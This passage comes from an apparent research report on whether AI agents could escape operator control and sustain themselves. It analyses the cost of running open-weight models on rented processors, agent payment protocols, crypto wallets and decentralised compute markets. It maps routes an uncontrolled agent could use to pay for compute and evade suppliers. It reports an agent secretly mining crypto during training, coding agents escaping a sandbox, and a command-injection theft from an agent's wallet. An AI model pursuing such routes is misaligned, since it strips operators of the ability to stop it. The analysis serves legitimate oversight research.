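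The same suppliers also limit how much control a careless company can give away. A company may grant its agent a permanent budget, but its bank can still freeze the account and its cloud provider can still end the rental. If an operator gives up control of an agent, the agent is beyond control only if these suppliers also fail to act, whether because they don't know, don't care or would lose too much by acting.

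The two replies are more worrying together than separately. In the example above, an agent that had lost all four inputs had a one in 10,000 chance of replacing them with one attempt at each. If permissions that its operator could no longer revoke still gave it three of the inputs, it would have to replace only the fourth, and its chance would be one in ten.

### Where the positions part

Both sides can agree that agents need human suppliers and still disagree about whether those suppliers could stop one. The disagreement comes down to these questions:

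- **Cost:** How much hardware and money does it take to run a capable model outside the large cloud companies? The cheaper it is, the more suppliers a defender has to cover.
- **Payment:** Can an agent receive and spend money without relying on a person's account, and can anyone freeze what it holds?
- **Helpers:** Will people rent machines, open accounts or do physical work for an agent, knowingly or not, and will they go on doing so once the authorities are looking for it?
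- **Strength of controls:** How well do hosts and payment companies detect customers who hide who they are, and how quickly can those customers come back after a ban?
- **Internal permissions:** How much power do operators already give agents over the systems they run on, and can they still take it back?
- **Ability to respond:** Can people notice an uncontrolled agent, find its machines and shut them down before it does serious harm, at a cost they are willing to bear?

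## What it costs to run a capable model outside the large clouds

An agent that has lost access to its operator's account could get a model in three ways. It could buy access by the token from a company that hosts open-weight models, rent processors and run the weights itself, or run on somebody else's machine, with or without the owner's knowledge. Buying by the token is usually cheapest, but it is the only option that requires a model host.

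### How much memory a model needs

A processor works quickly only with weights held in its own memory, so memory decides how many processors a model needs:

memory for the weights in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights file, commonly stored in 16 bits each. An operator can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which halves or quarters the memory they need but usually loses some accuracy.

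| Model size | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 120 billion parameters | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 1.05 trillion parameters | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |

Nvidia's H100, the processor that most price surveys track, has 80 GB of memory, so a 27-billion-parameter model fits on one at full 16-bit precision. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, fits on a standard machine with eight H100s (640 GB) only if its weights are reduced to 4 bits each.

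The model also needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text before writing the next token. An illustrative model with 60 layers, each storing 8 pairs of lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, needs 60 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 0.25 MB, per token. An agent with a record of 100,000 tokens would take up about 25 GB, nearly all the space a 27-billion-parameter model leaves free on one H100. The same space could hold ten sessions of 10,000 tokens.

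The trillion-parameter model leaves 115 GB of memory free on eight processors. Many large models store their intermediate results more compactly, and at 0.05 MB per token, that memory would hold 23 sessions of 100,000 tokens each.

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its roughly 120 billion, according to *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices. The next token may need a different 5.1 billion, so all the parameters have to stay in memory. This design makes a model faster and cheaper to run, but it doesn't reduce the number of processors needed to hold it.

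Serving several sessions at once saves more. To generate one token, a processor has to read the active weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. It can use the same read to generate one token in each of many sessions. An extra session therefore adds little cost until the machine runs out of memory or reaches its maximum arithmetic speed.

### Rent and break-even income

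*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at about $2.35 an hour in March 2026. It was published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing power. At that price, one processor costs about $1,700 for a month of 730 hours, and eight cost about $13,700. Older processors are cheaper. In November 2026, Akash (2026), a marketplace for rented processors, put the price of an 80 GB A100, which would also hold the 27-billion-parameter model, at about $1,073 a month.

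To work out what an agent would have to earn, suppose it rents N processors at P dollars an hour and runs S sessions at once. Each session spends a share u of its time on paid work and earns w dollars for each hour of it. The agent pays N × P an hour and takes in S × u × w, so it breaks even when

w = (N × P) ÷ (S × u)

The table assumes that every session always has paid work (u = 1). Its last row uses the 28 November H100 price of $2.95 from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

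| Hardware | Rent per month | Needed per hour, 1 session | 10 sessions | 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 at $2.35 | $1,700 | $2.35 | $0.24 | Too little memory |
| Eight H100s at $2.35 | $13,700 | $18.80 | $1.88 | $0.38 |
| Eight H100s at $2.95 | $17,200 | $23.60 | $2.36 | $0.47 |

Segerie's 2024 example assumed one processor at $1 an hour. A single session of a trillion-parameter model would now have to earn about $20 an hour, but with fifty sessions, each would need to earn less than $1 an hour. If the sessions had paid work only a quarter of the time, the amounts in the table would quadruple.

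Running parallel sessions lowers the income needed from each one, but the agent still has to earn $13,700 every month. It also needs savings upfront. The one-year prices in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* assume that the customer pays about 25% in advance, which is about $41,000 for eight processors at $2.35 an hour each.

### What long agent tasks cost in practice

In September 2026 a consultancy called The Call Center Doctors rented a server with four H200s, which are H100s with more memory, to test running its agents on the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead of Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* reports that on the firm's usual mix of coding work, the server generated at most about 213 tokens a second and cost $440.88 a day. The same work through DeepSeek's own API would have cost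 $184 to $223.

An agent that rented this server and sold the same work at DeepSeek's prices would earn back about half its rent. This supports the objection that competition would leave a self-funding agent little or no profit from honest work. The agent would have to find cheaper hardware or sell something that customers could not get for less by buying tokens themselves.

The consultancy rented the machine at a discounted rate of $9.19 an hour, or about $221 a day, which is close to what DeepSeek would have charged. But at that rate the provider can reclaim the machine at any time, and it did so within minutes of the last test. The firm also needed five attempts, each with 10 to 15 minutes of loading, to get the model running stably. An agent running on such machines would need to keep its records elsewhere and would lose working time each time it moved.

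The server was expensive because the agents mostly reread old text. For every token they wrote, they read back about 1,000 that the model had already seen. Over 27 days in September, when they were still running on Claude, the consultancy's agents wrote 393 million tokens and read 388.5 billion, of which 374.2 billion came from a cache of text already processed. DeepSeek's off-peak prices per million tokens are $0.60 for writing, $0.15 for reading new text and $0.003 for reading cached text. The total comes to about $3,500:

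- Writing: 393 million tokens at $0.60 per million, or about $240.
- Reading new text: 14.3 billion tokens at $0.15 per million, or about $2,150.
- Rereading cached text: 374.2 billion tokens at $0.003 per million, or about $1,120.

Writing accounts for only 7% of the bill. DeepSeek advertises $0.60 per million written tokens, but these agents would have cost about $8.90 per million once reading is included. On the rented server at its normal price, each million would have cost about $24. Ornn calculates $0.29 to $0.98 per million on rented hardware under ordinary conditions, and $0.12 to $0.35 on fully used machines. These figures are not directly comparable because the models and machines differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the long records that agents reread.

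The cost of running an agent can grow faster than the length of its task. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the agent sends the whole record back to the model at every step. After 100 steps, the model has read about 5 million tokens. After 1,000 steps, it has read about 500 million, so a task ten times as long requires a hundred times as much reading. Caching makes each reread cheap, and an agent can shorten its record by summarising it. Even so, if the price of a token falls tenfold, an agent can't necessarily run ten times as long for the same money.

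Cheaper models may also take more attempts. The consultancy estimated that each finished code change would cost $1.15 to $4.90 with DeepSeek, compared with about $1 on its Claude subscriptions. It assumed that DeepSeek would use more tokens, fail more often and need Claude to check its work. The firm never tested the estimate, because its reviewers kept the coding agents offline after repeatedly finding ways for code to escape the sandbox.

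For most agents, then, renting processors makes sense only if token sellers refuse to serve them. Ornn cites September 2026 figures in which 18 to 22 sellers served each of several popular open-weight models, and the most expensive charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. An agent banned by the cheapest seller could switch to another. On the consultancy's figures, that would still cost less than renting a server unless the new seller charged more than about twice as much as the cheapest. Ornn warns that the sellers are not fully interchangeable, since some run a model at lower precision or less reliably.

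### How far behind the frontier cheap hardware is

A model can also run on a gaming computer, without a token seller or a cloud company. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, a leading model when it came out in December 2024, had scored 75%.

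Spread over three years, a $2,500 card costs about $70 a month. If it draws 600 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $66. An agent could cover both by earning 19 cents an hour. Getting the card would be the hard part, because a person has to buy it, plug it in and leave it running.

Benchmarks probably overstate how capable these small models are. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The tests were also mostly exam questions or comparisons of single answers, which reveal little about how well the models handle tasks that take hours. Memory also limits how much text a model can work with at once. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up half of the card's 32 GB. The other half holds about 65,000 tokens of context at 0.25 MB per token.

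By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, had several estimates for open-weight models of any size but no newer one for gaming cards. In October 2025, these models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. From January to May 2026, the gap was four months. The gap was wider in some fields. In autumn 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

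The four-month figure describes the best open-weight models, which generally need data-centre hardware. Someone with one gaming card has to use a weaker model. But a model behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in its cyber ranking, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000.

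The gap might widen. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that US limits on access to advanced processors could delay new models from Z.AI, which makes GLM, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. A delay would not affect models people have already downloaded.

### Why a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year for the models that gave the best value. It calculates cost by multiplying the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest price available at the time, for dates between April 2024 and late 2025.

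Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and part from competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues isolated technical progress by looking only at open-weight models, which sellers cannot mark up much because anyone may host them, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Prices still fell by a factor of about three a year, because developers had learned to get the same performance from less computation, for example by training small models to imitate large ones.

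Over the same period, the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Each new generation reached higher scores by using larger models and longer chains of reasoning, which offset the savings. The best models available at any time therefore stay expensive to run, even though a fixed level of ability becomes cheap within a year or two.

It is less certain how far this applies to agents. Of the three benchmarks, only the one on software engineering resembles agent work, and it had so little data that Gundlach and colleagues could not rule out that there had been no progress. The rate also varied with performance. On the science questions, the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

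How well a control on large hardware rentals stops agents depends on how much ability an agent needs to cause serious harm or earn enough to cover its costs. If that level stays fixed, more and more people will be able to afford to run a model that reaches it, and the control will stop fewer agents each year. If the level rises with the frontier, because defenders use better models too or customers stop paying for outdated work, agents will keep needing expensive machines.

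### Rising rents and the shortage of 2026

Processors became more expensive to rent even as a given level of ability became cheaper. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. The firm attributes this to demand for coding agents, AI-generated video and open-weight models, and to a memory shortage that pushed up the price of servers. Processors rented by the hour were sold out from February to April.

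Surveys disagree on what happened next, but most show further increases. Rents had risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Eight H100s would cost $16,000 a month at the lower price and $20,600 at the advertised price, and a customer with no history or contacts would probably pay closer to the advertised price. When S&P Global Energy began publishing daily rental prices on 1 December, it said that comparable capacity was hard to value because offers differ so much.

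In late November, a price cut by SpaceX suggested that the shortage of the newest processors might be easing. The company, which rents out part of its computing capacity, cut prices for Nvidia's Blackwell generation by up to 35%, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026). But rental prices across the market still rose in the week to 28 November, by 14.7% for the H200 and by 4.7% for the B200, which is a Blackwell processor, EconoTimes reports.

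The cost of running a model of a given ability is still falling, but higher rents for computing power have slowed the fall. If technical progress cuts the computation needed to a third in a year and rents rise 35% over the same year, the cost falls by more than half (1.35 ÷ 3 = 0.45).

The world's stock of AI processors could serve 4.6 times as many agent requests in mid-2026 as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). One reason is that a GB300, the top processor of the Blackwell generation, can in theory handle eight times as many requests as an H200, although it reached only about half its predicted rate in a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3. The closely related B300 rented for only 1.6 times as much as an H200 in late November, so the newest machines may run agents at the lowest cost per session.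 However, they are hard to rent in small numbers, and SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that some large providers had stopped renting out single machines.

Scarcity makes it harder for an agent to rent processors unnoticed. According to SemiAnalysis, most rental contracts last at least six months, and customers negotiate them directly with providers. When capacity is short, providers can choose their customers and demand larger upfront payments. An agent seeking eight H100s would have to compete with established companies and might have to answer a salesperson's questions.

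But scarcity also creates new suppliers. SemiAnalysis heard of customers dividing up the processors they had rented and subletting them, and these customers may ask their subtenants fewer questions than the cloud company asked them. Older processors have also stayed in use. Ornn found that the share of A100s on rent rose from 74% in March to 90% in September, which still left 10% available. China has its own market. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an October 2026 quote of 84,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a five-year contract, or $12,000 at seven yuan to the dollar.

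The protection that scarcity gives depends on strong demand, and could disappear if demand weakened. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, sees SpaceX's discount as a sign that a shakeout has begun, and expects it to leave many smaller operators with debts and unwanted processors. This is one commentator's forecast, but if it came true, an indebted company with idle machines would have more reason to accept a customer who paid promptly and disclosed little.

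## Payment systems and credentials built for AI agents

Even a hosting company that asks its customers few questions expects payment, and until recently an agent could rarely pay without a person's help. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) explains why with the example of an imaginary entrepreneur starting an online business. To register a web address, he has to create an account, enter his card details and type in a code sent to his phone. The cloud company then asks for his business and payment details again. Even services that software can use through an API make him fill in web forms first.

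Payment companies also ask for government identification, an address and a phone number, set puzzles meant to stop software, and analyse how each visitor's browser behaves. Their fraud systems treat a rapid series of purchases as suspicious. Small purchases are also uneconomic by card because the fee is typically 30 cents plus a percentage, which is more than three times the price of a ten-cent purchase.

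Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino work for a payments start-up and want these barriers removed so that agents can trade freely. The same barriers help anyone trying to stop an agent, although companies built them to prevent fraud and block bots. They do little to stop an agent that has a person's help. An operator can open the accounts and give the agent a card number. The agent can then copy the number elsewhere, or spend up to the credit limit until someone cancels the card.

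Companies have since built payment systems around delegated credentials, which are keys, tokens or card numbers that let an agent act on a person's account within set limits.

### Signed mandates and card payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click on a "buy" button with signed digital records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so conventional software has to do all the checking, with no language model involved. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

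1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the contents and price.
2. A trusted program shows the purchase to the user, who signs both mandates.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, which checks it and releases a payment credential for that purchase.
4. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the basket it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential covers that basket.
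5. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

The user can also approve a purchase in advance by signing "open" mandates that set conditions and name the agent's cryptographic key. Worldline, a payments company, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition trainers as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. When the trainers go on sale, the agent signs the final mandates with its key, without anyone approving the final basket. The shop and the credential provider then check the purchase against the user's conditions.

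The first version of AP2 focused on purchases made with the user present. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent. It also announced the protocol's donation to the alliance, an industry association that sets login standards.

Version 0.2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but its main specification doesn't describe how to withdraw one early. To prevent an agent from using one approval for several purchases, Version 0.2 also forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. Because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, this rule protects the user only if shops and credential providers can detect when an agent breaks it.

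AP2 supports cards and other forms of payment. Online card payments already use tokens in place of real card numbers, and companies can issue tokens that work only within an agent's allowance. According to *Errors and Recovery*, a guide from Basis Theory, which sells payment tools to developers, a request fails if it exceeds the amount left, if the allowance has expired or if someone has cancelled it. An expired allowance cannot be revived, so the agent needs a new one.

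Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a way to prove what a user approved. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, explains that it links the user to a cryptographic key, often one held on their device, and records the limits they set. The bank that issued the card, the card network and the shop can each check this record without relying on anyone's private logs. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group turning such contributions into a standard. The card networks are therefore writing the terms on which they will accept agents, and those terms link each payment to an identifiable customer.

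### Paying without an account

The web's technical standards have long included an error code, 402, for "Payment Required", but almost nobody used it. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed a protocol called x402 that does. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a website answers an agent's request with the 402 code and payment instructions. The agent pays, receives proof of purchase and repeats its request with the proof attached.

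Agents usually pay in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to a national currency. *Process a payment*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes a sample request for ten cents in the dollar stablecoin USDC. The request specifies the recipient's address and a five-minute time limit, but does not ask for the buyer's name. A seller who needs only payment can serve the agent without opening an account for it.

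In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* announced support for a version of x402 in which the agent agrees to a maximum price and the seller charges for what the agent uses. This suits language models, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens an answer will take. Agents can already pay for each call to a model through a company called BlockRun, so their developers don't have to manage keys and subscriptions with every model company.

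Where sellers accept such payments, an agent looking for new suppliers has one fewer obstacle. In the earlier hypothetical example, removing the need for an account would raise the agent's chance of getting everything it still needs in a single round of attempts from 0.01% to 0.1%. The agent would still need a funded wallet and a host willing to take payment this way.

Stripe, a large payment processor, shows how quickly the industry has changed. In January 2025, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino cited its bot detection as an example of a system designed to keep software out, though they noted that Stripe and Coinbase had released toolkits for agents. Stripe now owns Privy, which provides wallets that agents can spend from. Stripe and a company called Tempo have also written the Machine Payment Protocol, an alternative to x402.

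### A purchase under a spending cap

Amazon's AgentCore payments service, which AWS released in preview in May 2026 and for general use in August, adds spending limits to these protocols. It divides the operator's role between the developer, who builds and runs the agent, and the end user, who owns the money it spends.

The developer first creates a wallet for the user. According to AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions*, the user must then put money into it and separately give the agent permission to spend. With a Coinbase wallet, this permission lasts 7, 30, 60 or 90 days. With a Privy wallet, it lasts until the user revokes it.

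The developer also opens a payment session. Every session has an expiry time, but a spending limit is optional. AWS's *Create a payment session* gives an example with a $100 limit and a 60-minute expiry time.

Suppose a research agent in that session requests a market report that costs ten cents:

1. The website replies with the 402 code and its price.
2. The payment software around the agent passes the request to AgentCore, which checks that the session is still open and has at least ten cents left.
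3. AgentCore obtains a token that works only for this payment and uses it to have the wallet provider sign the transaction.
4. The software sends the signed proof to the website, which releases the report.

The session now has $99.90 left, and no one has approved the purchase. Payments are automatic by default, but a developer can require a person to approve each one.

After a thousand such purchases, the session reaches its limit and AgentCore refuses the next request. The agent keeps running, and the wallet may still contain money. The developer's software might then report the failure to the agent or open another session. If it opened a new $100 session every hour, the agent could spend $2,400 a day. The cap would then limit how fast the agent spent money but not how much it spent in total. Even with a cap of $20 an hour, the agent could rent eight H100s at the March 2026 price.

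If the user revokes the agent's permission, the agent can no longer make payments from that wallet, even if its session has time and money left. The developer can separately delete the session. Neither step reverses earlier purchases. If the agent had paid for a month's hosting in advance, it would keep its server until the month ended or the host intervened.

An agent might also try to raise its own limit. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes separate permissions for configuring sessions and making payments, so that no single role can both raise a budget and spend it. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the limit, so text designed to trick the agent cannot override it. The agent could still waste the money it is allowed to spend.

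This protection depends on developers keeping the permissions separate. AWS also offers a plug-in that lets an AI coding agent set up the whole system, including the sessions and their limits. The user would still have to fund the wallet and authorise spending, but if a developer gave one agent both sets of permissions, it could set its own spending limit.

The main arrangements divide responsibility as follows:

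| Arrangement | Who is identified | Who sets the limit | Who can stop payments | Does a person approve each purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number given to an agent | The cardholder | The bank, through the credit limit | The cardholder or the bank | Not necessarily |
| AP2 with the user present | The user, or a trusted company that provides the agent | The user, by approving the basket | The user, by not signing, or the credential provider | Yes |
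| AP2 with the user absent | The same, plus the agent's key | The user, through conditions signed in advance | The credential provider; otherwise the mandate expires | No |
| x402 alone | A wallet address | Whoever controls the wallet | Whoever controls the wallet | Only if the agent's software requires it |
| AgentCore | The developer to AWS; the user to the wallet provider | The developer, through the session, and the user, through the balance | The user or the developer | Not by default |

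### Adoption and liability

The available figures show how many companies support these systems and how many services agents can buy, but not how much agents spend. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. During the preview, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* advertised a catalogue of more than 10,000 services that accept x402. By the general release, AWS had switched to a curated list.

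AWS's named customers include Anchor Browser, whose software lets agents buy access to paywalled pages, and the travel company Travala, which uses the service for hotel bookings. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed business transactions led by agents in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026. These examples show that agents can make commercial purchases, but not that many do. Kaushik cites forecasts of trillions of dollars in agent-led commerce by 2030, but forecasts are weak evidence of current use.

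There is just as little evidence about losses. AWS's post on guardrails discusses runaway spending and stolen keys as risks, but reports no cases of either and no independent test of its protections. Its description of the spending cap is good evidence of how the system is meant to work, but weaker evidence of how well it will withstand a capable agent or a careless developer.

AWS tells developers in its documentation that they are "solely responsible for any transactions, disputes, or payments liability" and that it has no custody of the wallets. These terms protect AWS but don't settle whether the developer, the user or the seller bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

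AP2 provides evidence for such disputes, but its specification leaves the rules for resolving them to others. Suppose the agent in Worldline's example bought trainers for €240 in the wrong size. If the user had specified a size, the signed mandate would show that the shop should have refused the order. If the user had mentioned only the price, the mandate would show that the purchase met their conditions.

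Liability affects control because someone who has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to stop the agent. That reason is strongest when a supplier can identify the responsible person, as AWS can through a developer's account. A seller that knows only a wallet address may have nobody to pursue.

### Whether these systems make agents easier to stop

When Google launched AP2, VentureBeat reported that agents could search for flights or compare suppliers but would not normally buy anything without a user's express approval. That approval step gave a person the chance to notice an odd purchase, such as a server nobody had asked for. In a session capped at $100, an agent can now make a thousand ten-cent payments, and a person might not look at any of them.

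The new systems give the owner other ways to notice and respond. AgentCore logs every attempted payment, including those it refuses, and developers can set alarms for unusual spending. After an incident, the logs could help investigators identify the hosts an agent had paid. But an alarm is useful only if someone responds to it, and a small hosting payment may not look unusual.

A delegated credential also leaves an agent with less to take to another machine than a borrowed card does. Users enter their card details on the wallet provider's site, which the agent cannot access, so an agent that copied itself elsewhere would have no card number to use. The tokens for individual payments are short-lived. If the agent paid for its model, storage and data from one wallet, the owner could cut off new spending on all three by revoking one permission.

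On balance, AgentCore gives an operator more control than handing over a card number, but less than approving every purchase, though it is more convenient than approval and keeps better records. The difference matters most when the agent can buy its own computing power, because computing power bought unnoticed might remain available after the agent's permission to spend has ended.

These protections work only if the owner uses them. An owner who wanted an agent to run indefinitely could set no spending cap, grant permission without an end date and keep adding money. Anyone with the wallet's address can also send it funds, so its balance is not a fixed limit. If customers paid into the wallet, the agent could cover its bills without further deposits from its owner, though the owner could still revoke its access.

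AgentCore's limits also apply only to the buyer's side. Because x402 is an open protocol, a seller can accept payment from a wallet that has no session, no spending cap and no developer with an AWS account. Every new service that accepts x402 therefore expands what agents can buy, including agents whose wallets nobody supervises.

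## Cryptocurrency wallets and decentralised computing markets

A cryptocurrency wallet consists of a secret key, which is a very large number, and an address calculated from it. To make a payment, the holder's software writes out the transaction, signs it with the key and sends it to a network of computers that keep a shared ledger called a blockchain. Those computers check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money, then record the payment. They don't check who is paying. In a self-custodial wallet, no company keeps the key, so an agent that has the key can spend the money without a bank account or proof of identity.

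Anyone with a copy of a wallet's private key can spend the money in it. An operator who sets up a wallet for an agent can keep a copy of the key and empty the wallet later, and whoever runs the agent's machine can normally read the key from its memory. Operators can also create a wallet that needs both their signature and the agent's, so that the agent can't pay without them. But if an agent moved its money to a new wallet whose key only it held, the operator couldn't cancel that key the way a bank cancels a card.

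In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call it a common misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They argue that a wallet doesn't make the agent better at deciding things for itself, and that it doesn't make the agent harder to shut down, because people still run the servers. It only lets the agent pay without someone approving each payment, which conventional payment services can also arrange. Blockchain payments add neutrality, since the network processes a payment from software like any other.

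*Self-Sovereign Agent* ranks agents' independence on a four-level scale. An agent that earns enough to cover its costs reaches only the second level, because it still runs on a particular host or through an account tied to someone's identity, and closing either one stops it even if it has money. The paper also compares ways for such an agent and its copies to divide their funds. If the copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can restrain them by withdrawing the funds, but loses both that control and the profits if each copy has its own wallet. According to the paper, shared wallets will probably appear first for this reason. A person would then still have a key to the wallet, but would also have a financial reason to leave the agents running.

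### Why Marino and Juels expect new kinds of harm

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, a position paper they revised in 2026, argue that cryptocurrency creates dangers that a bank account would not. Their argument rests on four properties:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government can halt a payment or freeze an ordinary wallet.
- Immutability: nobody can reverse a payment once the network has recorded it.
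- Pseudonymity: the ledger shows addresses but no names.
- Trustless exchange: a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, can hold money and pay it out automatically when someone meets its conditions. Neither side has to trust the other.

Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The first harm, which they call autonomy, is that nobody can remove the contract, so it could go on taking victims' money and paying the agent. The second, anonymity, is that investigators may be unable to work out whether an agent or a person wrote the contract, or which agent it was. The third, automaticity, arises if the agent publishes another contract that offers a reward for some harmful act. People could collect the reward even after someone had shut the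 agent down, and without knowing that an agent had offered it.

Much of this concerns harm that continues after the agent has stopped running. A contract that keeps defrauding people is a serious problem, but the agent that wrote it is no longer out of control. Anonymity matters more to whether suppliers can stop an agent, because a supplier has to know which customer to refuse. Automatic contracts could also help an agent find new suppliers, since someone selling computing power through one might never learn who the buyer was.

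Marino and Juels acknowledge that each property has gaps. The ledger is public, which has helped investigators trace payments to people. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has undone recorded transactions at least once, and some contracts have a built-in off switch. Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues. The two publications are compatible because a wallet can make an agent's payments hard to stop without making the agent itself hard to stop.

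Withholding wallets from agents may not be enough to prevent these harms. Marino and Juels warn that an agent could learn to use cryptocurrency even if nobody gives it access. An agent at an Alibaba-affiliated laboratory attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

### Three agents with wallets

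Truth Terminal, a chatbot launched in June 2024, is the best-known agent with a wallet. Marino and Juels report that someone gave it a wallet containing GOAT, a meme token (a cryptocurrency that people trade largely as a joke). The chatbot promoted the token online until its holding was worth more than $1 million. *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, a forum post, quotes a 2025 paper that describes the chatbot as managing its wallet independently. That implies that the chatbot decided on the payments, but its creator could still have had a copy of the wallet's key. The million dollars came from people bidding up the token's price, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot could support itself through paid work.

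The humans behind Lobstar Wilde are easier to identify. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn the money into $1 million. "Told him make no mistakes," he wrote, according to HodlFM. ForkLog reports that strangers then created a token named after Lobstar Wilde, gave the agent 5% of the supply and directed the token's fees to its wallet.

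Soon afterwards, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $310, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of the new token. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports that this was 52.4 million tokens, about a thousand times the 52,439 that would have been worth 4 SOL. Pash blamed a crash that had wiped the agent's record of the conversation.

Reports valued the transfer at between $250,000 and $450,000, but the recipient made only about $40,000 by selling the tokens, according to *AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*. There were too few buyers for that many tokens at the quoted price. At March 2026 prices, $450,000 would rent eight H100s for nearly three years, and $40,000 would rent them for about three months. An agent's wallet may therefore buy much less computing power than its stated value suggests. Some people on X suspected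 a publicity stunt because the token's price rose 32% after the transfer.

AIxbt, an agent that owned some ether, a cryptocurrency, lost about $100,000 worth of it to an attacker. Marino and Juels attribute the loss to command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to treat the attacker's text as an instruction. An attacker who can steer an agent doesn't need its secret key, because the agent will sign the payment itself.

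Pash supplied both the key and the starting money for Lobstar Wilde. Marino and Juels don't say who else held the keys to the other two wallets, and there is no known public record of who paid for the computing in any of the three cases. The cases show that agents can hold and lose large sums, but not that they can become operationally independent, because none of the three agents is known to have kept running after its operator tried to stop it.

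### Renting processors from many owners

Decentralised compute markets such as Akash, Theta and io.net let people rent out their processors to strangers, usually for cryptocurrency. Customers choose machines by price, capacity and location, and the network passes their payments to the owners. An AI agent could use such a market instead of a cloud company that requires a bank card.

In late 2025, Theta advertised savings of 50% to 70% on Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, and Akash reported average savings of 70% to 85% compared with Amazon's cloud. Allen and colleagues caution that nobody has systematically compared the cost of AI jobs on these networks and on ordinary clouds. A lower hourly price also doesn't guarantee savings, because a machine that costs 70% less per hour but generates tokens at 30% of the speed costs the same per token.

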